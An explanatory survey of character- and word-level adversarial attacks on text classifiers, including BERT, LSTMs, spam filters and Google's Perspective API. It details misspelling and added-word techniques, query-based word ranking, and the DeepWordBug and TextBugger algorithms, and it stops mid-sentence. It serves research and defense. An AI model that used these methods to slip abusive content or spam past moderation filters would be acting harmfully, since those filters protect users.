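# Character- and word-level attacks on text classifiers: unknown tokens and label cues

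## How a text classifier reads words, and two ways to mislead it

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and online forums use them to find abusive comments. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have already labelled. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its output matches those labels as often as possible.

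An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. The alteration, called a perturbation, can be tiny. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a one-line review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" moved the prediction from negative to positive. The classifier was a version of BERT, a neural language model Google released in 2018, that had been further trained on film reviews.

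Research on such errors repeatedly finds two weaknesses. First, the input may contain a string of letters that the classifier learned nothing about in training, as often happens with a misspelling. Second, it may contain a familiar word that happened to appear with one label in the training data, which pushes the score toward that label whatever the text means. Following a sentence from its letters to its label shows why attacks on either weakness work.

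### From letters to a score

A classifier computes with numbers, so text has to be converted into numbers first. A tokenizer divides the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. The tokens come from a vocabulary, a fixed list of strings that each have an integer ID. The ID picks out one row in a table of vectors, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. The row for "awful" becomes useful because the word appeared in many labelled reviews. A string outside the vocabulary has no row. Vocabularies vary widely in size. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

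The rest of the classifier combines the vectors into one score for each label. The simplest models do this by adding. Neural networks pass the vectors through many layers, which adjust each token's vector according to the neighbouring tokens. The classifier then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and predicts the label with the highest probability. All of these steps use only the vectors from the table, not the letters of the words.

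### One misspelling in four schemes

Suppose a reviewer writes "awfull" for "awful". A reader hardly slows down. What the classifier receives depends on the tokenizer:

| Scheme | "awful" | "awfull" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | awful | unknown token |
| Single characters | a, w, f, u, l | a, w, f, u, l, l |
| Subword tokens (illustrative splits) | awful | awful + l, or aw + full |
| Bytes | 97, 119, 102, 117, 108 | 97, 119, 102, 117, 108, 108 |

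Splitting text into whole words is the oldest of these schemes and the easiest to break. Neural translation models around 2015 typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015, *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*), while the English alphabet allows about 309 million six-letter strings. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) concluded in *TEXTBUGGER* that a deliberate misspelling will therefore nearly always be missing from the vocabulary.

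A word-level classifier needs a vector even for words outside its vocabulary, and the usual solution was a single placeholder, the unknown token (UNK). *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers replaced rare words with UNK before training, so that it acquired its own vector, and then used it for any new word afterwards. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish one unknown word from another, as *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) points out. "Awfull" and "wonderfull", for example, produce identical input, so misspelling a word has nearly the same effect as deleting it.

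Using characters avoids the problem, at least for English. Each letter has its own vector, and "awfull" only adds an "l" to "awful". But the model has to learn from data that those five letters in that order mean something, and the sequences are much longer, which slows training. Having a vector for every letter also doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret misspellings sensibly. Mielke and colleagues cite work that found character-level models more robust to noise, but also a survey of character-level translation systems that found them no more robust when the kind of text changed. A character-level model can still encounter unknown tokens, because most of the 143,859 code points in version 13.0 of Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, will never occur in a given training set.

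Subword tokens, a compromise between whole words and single characters, became the standard. Sennrich and colleagues adapted one method for making them, byte pair encoding (BPE), from data compression. BPE starts with each word as a string of characters plus an end-of-word mark. It then repeatedly counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in the training text and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. The only setting is the number of merges. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first merges produce a word-final "r", then "lo", then "low", then a word-final "er". A new word goes through the same merges in the same order, so "lower", which is not in the dictionary, becomes "low" plus "er". Both pieces already have vectors, so "lower" does not have to be treated as unknown.

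BERT uses WordPiece, a relative of BPE that scans a word from the left and always takes the longest piece in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes "awful", WordPiece would split "awfull" into "awful" and "l", keeping the word that carries the sentiment. A BPE tokenizer that merges "full" early could instead split it into "aw" and "full", losing that word. These splits are hypothetical, but researchers have reported similar ones. For "capitall", a historical spelling, Altıntaş and colleagues report "capital" and "l" from multilingual BERT's tokenizer, and "capit" and "all" from most of the other tokenizers. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the split of "robustnesss" as "robust", "ness" and "s".

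Errors inside a word tend to do more damage than an extra letter at the end. The tokenizers of GPT-2 and GPT-4o split "doctro", a misspelling of "doctor", into "doct" and "ro", while that of Llama 3.2 splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows that the longest-match rule splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", none of which means anything like "nature". This splitting of a familiar word into several unusual subword tokens is called fragmentation. Since 2021, researchers have tested how much it harms current models. A frequent misspelling such as "teh" may not be split at all, because a tokenizer built from web pages may well have its own token for it.

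Bytes are the numbers in which computers store text. Each plain English letter takes one byte, so the byte scheme treats "awfull" just as the character scheme does. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) notes that accented letters and other scripts typically take two or three bytes per character. The byte-level model of Xue and colleagues needs only 256 entries and three reserved IDs, one of which is an unknown token that they kept for convention and never used. As with characters, the drawback is longer sequences. In their training corpus, a subword token covered 4.1 bytes on average. The computation for one central operation of the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, grows with the square of the sequence length, so that operation takes roughly seventeen times as much computation for the same text.

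Many subword tokenizers now have byte fallback, which means they use tokens for the 256 bytes to represent strings they cannot otherwise build. However, *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for tokenizers, notes that Hugging Face's widely used Tokenizers library leaves byte fallback off by default, and that tokenizers often lack the full alphabet of bytes or characters. As a result, a tokenizer can handle a misspelling better than the correct spelling. In a Turkish example from Altıntaş and colleagues, multilingual BERT turned "ineğin", the correct spelling of "cow's", into an unknown token but split the misspelling "inekin" into two ordinary pieces.

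### A small classifier, misled twice

An invented example shows both weaknesses. A sentiment classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights to get a sum, *z*. The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which is 0.5 when *z* is zero. The weights are −2.0 for "awful", −1.2 for "dull" and +0.9 for "charm". The other words in the review and the unknown token have a weight of zero. The review is "An awful, dull film with little charm."

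| Input | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | −2.0 − 1.2 + 0.9 = −2.3 | 0.09 |
| "awful" misspelled | 0 − 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.3 | 0.43 |
| "awful" and "dull" misspelled | 0 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Spelling intact, two words of weight +1.5 added | −2.3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 0.7 | 0.67 |

Misspelling a word removes the evidence it gave the classifier. With "awful" misspelled, the prediction is still negative, but only barely. With "dull" misspelled too, the only evidence left is "charm", which counts in the film's favour even with "little" in front of it, because the classifier adds up word weights without considering how one word modifies another.

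The last row keeps every original word and adds false evidence. Suppose the review also says that the reviewer saw the film "on Thursday in Lisbon". "Thursday" and "Lisbon" each have a weight of +1.5 because the training reviews that mentioned them happened to be favourable, though neither word would improve a reader's opinion of the film. Such words are label cues, which are surface features that predict the label in a dataset without being a reason for it. Training gives weight to any word that correlates with the label, even by coincidence. Several studies from 2018 on measured how common label cues are in real datasets.

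The two attacks need different defenses. A spelling corrector would undo the misspellings but leave the added words, "Thursday" and "Lisbon", because they are spelled correctly. A different tokenizer may also change the effect of a misspelling while leaving the added words as effective as before. For example, if the tokenizer splits the misspelled word into "awful" and a neutral "l", the score stays at −2.3.

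The example makes the attack look easier than it may be in practice, because a real unknown token has a learned vector that can lean toward one label. If its weight were −0.5, two misspellings would bring the review only to 0.48, just short of the border.

### What counts as an adversarial example

The formal definition came to text from research on images. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker in that research as adding a small quantity Δ*x* to the input *x* while keeping the size of Δ*x* below a limit ε. This works for images because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, but no word differs from "awful" by a tiny amount, and subtracting one sentence from another has no obvious meaning.

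For text, a measure of similarity *S* takes the place of the subtraction. Let *F* be the classifier and *x* a text with correct label *y*, which *F* predicts correctly. An altered text *x*′ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

- *F*(*x*′) ≠ *y*: the prediction has changed to a wrong label.
- *S*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ ε: the similarity to the original has not fallen below the threshold.
- A human reader would still label *x*′ as *y*.

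Li and colleagues state the conditions on the prediction and the similarity in almost this form. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same.

The choice of *S* affects which altered texts count as valid adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of character edits that turn one text into the other, where a small distance means high similarity. This suits misspellings, since "awful" and "awfull" are one edit apart, but "now funny" and "not funny" are also one edit apart despite their different meanings. For word replacements, researchers usually use a second neural network to convert each sentence into a vector, then compare the vectors. This network can also make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*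 (2020) explains that if the similarity score is too high, an altered text with a different meaning passes as a valid adversarial example, and the experimenter blames the classifier for an error in the similarity model.

That is one reason to keep the human label as a separate condition. Another is that an edit can preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. It would be right to switch labels when "wherefore" replaces "why".

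They also sort the constraints an attack may place on its altered texts into four kinds: the meaning stays the same, the text stays grammatical, few characters change, and readers do not suspect tampering. Different attacks apply different constraints. Misspelling attacks do not require correct language and rely on readers to recognize the intended word.

### What the attacker can see, and how to count success

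In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model, including its gradients, which measure how fast each score changes as an input changes. For the small sentiment classifier, this amounts to reading the list of weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Gao and colleagues consider this case more realistic, because companies run their classifiers on their own servers and let customers send queries.

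An attacker who cannot see inside the model can still rank words by querying it. Four queries are enough for the review above. The full text gives a probability of "positive" of 0.09. Without "awful" it is 0.43, without "dull" 0.25 and without "charm" 0.04. The probability of "negative" falls by 0.33 when "awful" is removed and by 0.16 when "dull" is removed. These falls are the words' importance scores, and they rank the two words in the same order as their weights do. Longer texts need more queries, and Li and colleagues note that commercial services limit free use, so an attack that needs fewer queries is more practical.

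Two easily confused measures summarise an attack on a whole test set. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker alters them. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes. Inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack lower its accuracy under attack but are excluded from the success rate.

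Two classifiers can have the same accuracy under attack but different attack success rates. Suppose classifier A labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly before the attack, and the attack overturns 450 of them. Classifier B labels 600 correctly and loses 150. Both end with 450 correct answers, an accuracy under attack of 45%, but the attack success rate is 50% against A and 25% against B. B looks twice as robust by success rate, in good part because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Accuracy under attack equals the accuracy before the attack multiplied by one minus the success rate, so readers can convert one figure into the other only when a paper also reports the accuracy before the attack. Both figures also depend on the threshold ε, since an attacker who may change more will succeed more often against the same classifier.

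### The datasets

Five public datasets supply most of the test texts in the experiments that follow:

- **SST**, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: single sentences from film reviews, usually with the labels positive and negative.
- **MR**, short for Movie Review: also single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative.
- **IMDB**: whole film reviews, often several paragraphs long, positive or negative.
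- **AG News**: short news items under four topics (world, sport, business, and science and technology).
- **SNLI**, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus: pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither.

Results on different datasets are not directly comparable. An IMDB review has far more words for an attacker to alter than an MR sentence does, and random guessing is right about half the time on film reviews, a third of the time on SNLI and a quarter of the time on AG News.

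## Spam filters and the first attacks on neural classifiers, 2003 to 2017

Spammers exploited both weaknesses well before anyone tested neural text classifiers for them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers learned to fool filters that had worked well at first, by inserting words that seldom occur in spam and breaking up words common in spam with stray punctuation.

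### How a naive Bayes filter weighs words

Most of these filters used naive Bayes, a method that dates in spam filtering from 1998. It learns by counting. For each word *w*, the filter estimates how often the word appears in spam and how often in legitimate mail, and the logarithm of the ratio becomes the word's weight. To judge a message, the filter adds the weights:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate)]

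The filter blocks a message if the sum of its words' scores exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, which allows the filter to add their scores.

Suppose "mortgage" is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "refinance" twenty times. Their weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 2.3 and 3.0. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail and a threshold of zero, a message containing both words scores 5.3 and the filter blocks it. A spammer who writes "m0rtgage" and "r.efina.nce" removes both weights from the score, because the filter has no counts for those strings. A spammer who keeps the correct spelling can instead add three words that are each eight times as common in legitimate mail. Each contributes −2.1, which brings the total to about −0.9, below the threshold,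 and the formula doesn't limit how far such words can lower the score.

A filter can learn a disguise from a few labelled messages that contain it. But the number of possible disguises is practically unlimited, as Lee and Ng point out in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005), so no filter is likely to be trained on them all. Added spaces also make the tokenizer put word boundaries in the wrong places.

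In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu judged that spammers' methods were sometimes clever but had not yet been very effective against statistical filters.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter spam but not legitimate mail. The adversary receives a reward for each spam message that gets through, minus a penalty for each change. The adversary therefore looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the message's score below the threshold, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the reward. If the only permitted change is adding words, at a penalty of one unit each, the best plan is to start with the words most indicative of legitimate mail. In the experiments the reward was 20 units, enough to offset 20 added words.

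The classifier then prepares for this plan. For every incoming message *x*′, it works out which original spam messages *x* the adversary would have turned into *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(*x*′ | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over all *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′

Here *A* is the adversary's plan, which leaves some messages unchanged. A message becomes suspicious if it barely looks legitimate and does so because of words a spammer would have added.

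One of the two test collections, Ling-Spam, held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. When blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481. When the adversary could add words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adversary-aware classifier missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, was less effective against naive Bayes, which missed 408 spam messages, but harder to defend against, since the adversary-aware classifier still missed 164.

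The recovery from 481 to 93 depends on generous assumptions. The adversary knows every weight in the filter, the classifier is given the adversary's costs and plan, and the adversary believes it is facing an ordinary naive Bayes filter. When Dalvi and colleagues had the two players take turns repeatedly on Ling-Spam, the game never reached an equilibrium if the adversary attacked by adding words. Words added in one round became so common in spam that they no longer suggested legitimate mail. The adversary then dropped them until they suggested legitimate mail again, and the classifier's average result alternated between two values.

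### Good words, with and without queries

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examined how a spammer who cannot read a filter's weights could find innocent words. Lowd and Meek tested two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds word weights but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters' thresholds were set so that they wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attribute partly to labelling errors. They measured an attack by the number of words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

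A spammer who can't query the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word frequencies. Words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. With the best lists of these, it took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

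Those two figures make guessing look somewhat easier than it was. The list for naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, and the list for maximum entropy came from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Against maximum entropy, the Reuters list needed 735 words. A spammer without access to the filter would not have known which source to choose.

An attacker who can query the filter can search systematically. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with one legitimate and one spam message and changes single words until it finds two messages that differ by one word but receive different labels, so both are probably close to the threshold. The algorithm then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that the filter barely blocks. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer version also ranks the good words by testing them against words that count as evidence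 of spam.

| Method | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

On unaltered mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It was also far easier to defeat with queries, because it gave some words very large weights. Training it to use smaller weights raised the number of words an attacker needed by 60% to 100%, but it remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would resist attack. One list of good words works on most spam messages, which makes such lists a forerunner of the universal triggers that researchers found for neural models in 2019.

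Retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. They altered the spam in 5,000 messages, added the results to the training data with extra weight, and tested the filters on another 5,000. Before retraining, attacks using the first good words found cut the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. Attacks using the best words cut it by 87.2% and 99.9%. After retraining, a filter under attack blocked at most 0.15% less spam than it had originally.

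The recovery is impressive, but the test appears to have reused the word lists the filters had just retrained on. A real spammer would look for new words, as the adversary did in the repeated game. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they assume and hope filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

### Restoring disguised words

Retraining is less promising against misspellings, because each word has so many. Lee and Ng instead tried to restore the original text before it reached the filter. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model for inferring a hidden sequence from an observed one. Here the hidden sequence is the letters the spammer meant to write, and the observed one is the text that arrived.

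Lee and Ng's model stores a dictionary of 45,475 words as a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch. For each letter on a branch, the model allows for the letter itself, a character that looks or sounds similar, an omission, or extra inserted characters. Lee and Ng estimated the probabilities of these events from 160 lines of spam that they had corrected by hand. Given a disguised text, a search algorithm looks for the most probable path through the tree.

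On 606 new lines of spam, the model restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It also wrongly changed ordinary words outside its dictionary, turning "dieting" into "editing" and "scathing" into "scratching". An extension for unknown words corrected both errors but reduced the restoration rate to 92.0%.

Lee and Ng did not run a spam filter on the restored text, so the experiment does not show how much more spam a filter would have caught. The model was also slow, processing 240 characters a second, or ten seconds for a 2,400-character email. A follow-up paper, *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (2007), describes the earlier model's huge number of states as undesirable in practice.

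A simpler approach is to treat any sign of disguise as evidence of spam. Lee and Ng tried this with a classifier that counted features such as out-of-dictionary words and non-alphabetic characters inside words. It recognised disguised lines with only 70% accuracy, because legitimate mail also contains many typing errors, emoticons and odd web addresses.

### The move to neural networks

Neural networks do more than add up word weights, so they might not have had these problems. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tested a recurrent network on film reviews. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a summary of what it has read so far. Theirs had a vocabulary of 10,000 words plus an unknown token.

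The attack was white-box. For each word in a review, the gradient gives the direction to move the word's vector to lower the current label's score. A small step in that direction would almost never land on another word's vector, so the algorithm substitutes the dictionary word whose vector lies most nearly in that direction, then continues with other words until the label changes.

Papernot and colleagues trained a network on roughly 2,000 reviews, which it then classified perfectly. Replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of an average of 71.06, made it misclassify all of them. Its accuracy on unseen reviews was only 78.21% even without an attack, so it had probably memorised much of its training data.

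The larger problem is that the algorithm has no rule that protects grammar or meaning. In the one example that Papernot and colleagues print, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" becomes "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Readers who could make sense of the new sentence would probably still call it negative. But the same procedure could replace "awful" with "excellent", and then the network's new label would be correct. Papernot and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so their 100% error rate is not a success rate for adversarial examples as defined earlier. They left grammar and meaning to future work.

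In February 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a commercial service that scores how toxic a comment is. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) attacked it that same month in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine phrases from the service's demonstration page and altered the offensive words with dots, spaces or misspellings, which lowered the scores from 79–91% to 2–20%.

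They also tried the reverse by negating the insults, so that a phrase calling people idiots now said they were not idiots. The scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective was evidently responding much more to the offensive word than to the sentence's meaning. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that words for religion, race and gender had also become label cues, because most training comments containing them were toxic.

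Hosseini and colleagues tested nine phrases, choosing the edits by hand and trying variants until the score dropped, so their results show that Perspective could be fooled but don't give an error rate. They report that it was somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) reports that Jigsaw had by then deployed a new generation of the model, so the results also describe an older version.

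### What was still missing in 2017

By 2017 there was good reason to believe that neural text classifiers shared the weaknesses of spam filters, but it was much less clear how often an attack would succeed while leaving the text readable. To measure this, experimenters needed an automatic way to choose the edits, so that they could attack thousands of texts, and a test of whether people still understood the edited texts.

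*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) automated the choice of which words to change. Its algorithm ranks words by importance and, in that order, removes adverbs or replaces words with synonyms, genre keywords or typing errors that are also real words, such as "god" for "good". It uses gradients to do this quickly, and it checks meaning with a computed similarity score instead of human judgement.

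Samanta and Mehta also objected that people can easily spot Hosseini and colleagues' edits, which might therefore not count as good adversarial examples. This objection conflates keeping an edit unnoticed with keeping the text understandable. Someone sending an insult only needs the target to understand it, and the target still can when a dot in the word makes it look odd.

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) identified influential words from gradients or, in a black-box version of the attack, by blanking out one word at a time. They wrote many of the changes by hand. For example, adding an invented sentence about an aircraft appearing in a romantic film changed an article's classification from transport to film, much as adding words typical of legitimate mail gets spam past a filter. In a revised version of the paper, from 2018 or later, 23 students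 classified altered texts as accurately as originals (94.8% against 94.2%) and located only 12 of 594 changes. But each example took about 15 minutes and some manual work to compose, and the main experiment used only 26. Liang and colleagues left full automation to later work, and in 2018 DeepWordBug and TextBugger automated the choice of misspellings.

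## Misspelling important words until they are unknown, 2018

DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, and TextBugger, by Li and colleagues, rank the words of a text by their influence on the prediction, then alter the most influential ones, mostly by misspelling them. The attacks targeted neural networks and text-analysis services sold by large companies, and the results apply to the technology of 2018.

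### Why a misspelled word is usually unknown

There are 26^*n* strings of *n* letters, or about 8 billion for seven letters. Gao and colleagues estimate that a typical vocabulary holds no more than 50,000 words of all lengths. Even if all of them had seven letters, a random seven-letter string would match one only once in about 160,000 tries. An attacker who changes one letter of an important word can therefore expect to turn it into the unknown token.

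The calculation slightly overstates the attacker's chance of producing an unknown word, because a misspelled word is more likely than a random string to be another real word, especially if it is short. Of the 75 strings that differ from "not" by one letter, more than a dozen are ordinary English words, including "hot", "net" and "now". Gao and colleagues call this a collision and expect it to be rare, which is true for a word like "computer" but false for "not".

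### Four ways to score a word

DeepWordBug is a black-box attack, so it ranks words by querying the classifier. Let *F* be the classifier's score for the label it originally predicted, and let the text consist of the words *x*₁ to *xₙ*. Gao and colleagues propose four word importance scores:

- **Replace-1:** *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*, …, *xₙ*) − *F*(*x*₁, …, UNK, …, *xₙ*), where the unknown token stands in place of *xᵢ*.
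- **Temporal Head:** *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*) − *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁), the change when the text up to that point gains the word *xᵢ*.
- **Temporal Tail:** *F*(*xᵢ*, …, *xₙ*) − *F*(*xᵢ*₊₁, …, *xₙ*), the same comparison for the rest of the text, with and without *xᵢ* at its start.
- **Combined:** Temporal Head + λ × Temporal Tail, where the experimenter sets the weight λ.

The Replace-1 score measures a word's importance by replacing it with the unknown token and recording how far the classifier's score falls. A word-level model also reads a misspelling as the unknown token, unless the misspelling happens to be another word in its vocabulary. Misspelling only that word therefore lowers the score by exactly the amount already measured. An attacker who can't insert the unknown token directly can type a nonsense string instead.

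The two temporal scores suit recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They ask how much a word adds to what comes before it or after it, which can give quite different answers. Take the review "The jokes are not funny", and suppose that a classifier gives it a score of 0.90 for "negative". The scores here are invented, with 0.50 for an empty text and λ set to 1:

| Word | "Negative" score with UNK in its place | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
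|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| jokes | 0.87 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| are | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| not | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| funny | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.40 | −0.25 |

To get the Temporal Head score of "not", the attacker subtracts the "negative" score for "The jokes are" (0.48) from the one for "The jokes are not" (0.75). For the Temporal Tail score, the attacker subtracts the score for "funny" (0.10) from the one for "not funny" (0.88). All four methods rank "not" first, and misspelling that one word changes the label by lowering the "negative" score to 0.15. Replace-1 ranks "funny" second, because the sentence sounds less negative without it, but Temporal Tail ranks it last, because "funny" on its own is praise.

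### The edits and the experiments

After ranking the words, DeepWordBug makes one small edit in each, starting from the top of the list. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("Taem" for "Team"), substitute a random letter ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam"). A swap counts as two units of edit distance and the other edits count as one. The algorithm continues until it reaches a fixed limit, which was 30 units in the main experiments, even if the label changes before then.

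Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of network. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to retain information over longer texts. It took whole words as input and read each text in both directions. The other was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along its input and here took single characters. The eight datasets were AG News, DBPedia encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, Yahoo! Answers questions in ten categories, Amazon and Yelp reviews (each in a version with two labels and one with five), and spam and legitimate email from Enron.

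For comparison, they also chose the places to edit at random, and by the size of the gradient. The table gives the average fall in accuracy over the eight datasets as a share of the original accuracy:

| How the attack chose what to edit | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| By gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
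| Temporal Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The paper's headline figures, 68% for the LSTM and 48% for the CNN, are the best results in each column. Both measure the fall in accuracy relative to the original accuracy. On DBPedia, for instance, Temporal Tail reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 98.7% to 28.5%, a relative fall of 71%. A relative fall is about the same as an attack success rate as long as the edits seldom turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

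One entry in the gradient results must be a misprint. For the LSTM on AG News, the paper reports that accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5% but lists the decrease as 10%, when the relative decrease would be 46%. If the accuracies are right, the average decrease for the gradient method is about 21% rather than 16.5%, still far below Replace-1. The gradient method did worse even though it has full access to the model and Replace-1 does not. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, but a misspelling replaces the whole vector with another that may be far from it.

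### How much of the text had to change

The limit of 30 edits allowed the attack to change a larger share of short texts than of long ones. Gao and colleagues point out that the Enron emails averaged 190 words, so the attack changed only 16% of the words in an average email. AG News items averaged about 41 words, so with one edit per word, the attack could misspell nearly three quarters of an average item. Nobody tested whether people could still classify the altered texts. Gao and colleagues rely on psychological research in which people could still read text with jumbled letters, though about 11% more slowly, and they acknowledge that readability is subjective.

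Misspelling randomly chosen words under the same limit had little effect. On AG News it lowered the LSTM's accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, which is hard to reconcile with 30 unknown words in an item of 41, and the paper offers no explanation. Older evidence also points to a weak effect. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes a 2007 experiment in which spelling noise in up to 40% of the words hurt topic classifiers less than expected. Most of the affected words were probably uninformative, so an attacker gains by knowing which words to misspell.

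A year later, *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gave better evidence that a few edits suffice. It allowed one or two edits per sentence, only inside words of at least four letters, and tried every possible edit instead of ranking words first. The accuracy of a word-level LSTM on SST fell from 79.2% to 58.6% with one edit and to 40.2% with two, which is worse than guessing. In a small check, readers identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

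### Is the unknown token responsible?

If misspellings work because they produce the unknown token, the kind of misspelling should hardly matter. Gao and colleagues compared the four edits on a word-level LSTM with an original accuracy of 88.45%. Substitution and insertion both reduced it to 12.28%, deletion to 14.06% and swapping to 14.77%. Substitution and insertion would be expected to give the same result if both turned the same words into the same token. Swapping was a little weaker because each swap uses two units of the limit. Varying the vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words made very little difference, since even 20,000 words are a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

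An accuracy of 12% is well below the 25% that guessing would achieve with four topics, so the attack did more than erase information. This is because the ranking selects the words that support the correct label and leaves those that support other labels, just as misspelling "awful" and "dull" left only "charm".

The unknown token can also become a label cue. In the Enron data, 70% of its occurrences were in spam, so each word a spammer disguises adds a little evidence against the message. Gao and colleagues concluded that their attack worked better at making legitimate mail look like spam than the reverse. Still, in one example, misspelling "news" and "thousands" lowered a message's spam score from 1.00 to 0.14, even though the message already contained two unknown tokens.

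Altered texts that fooled one network often fooled others. Gao and colleagues tested texts altered to fool one LSTM on other LSTMs, which differed in their word vectors and in whether they read in one direction or both. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. But all the models were word-level LSTMs with an unknown token, so a misspelling that replaced a word with that token in one model would usually do the same in the others.

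The unknown-token explanation also suggests correcting the spelling before the classifier reads the text. An off-the-shelf autocorrector raised accuracy under attack from about 12% to 75% for single substitutions, 82% for single insertions, and 62% for deletions. When the attack deleted two letters per word, accuracy recovered only to 34%. Deletions are harder to correct because each missing letter removes information about the intended word.

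### TextBugger's search

TextBugger's black-box version reduces the number of queries by ruling out whole sentences before it searches for important words. This relies on the assumption that most sentences in a review report facts and only a few express the opinion. TextBugger submits each sentence to the classifier separately and discards any whose predicted label differs from that of the full text. It then searches the remaining sentences in order of the classifier's confidence, starting with the highest.

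Within a sentence, TextBugger scores each word by deleting it:

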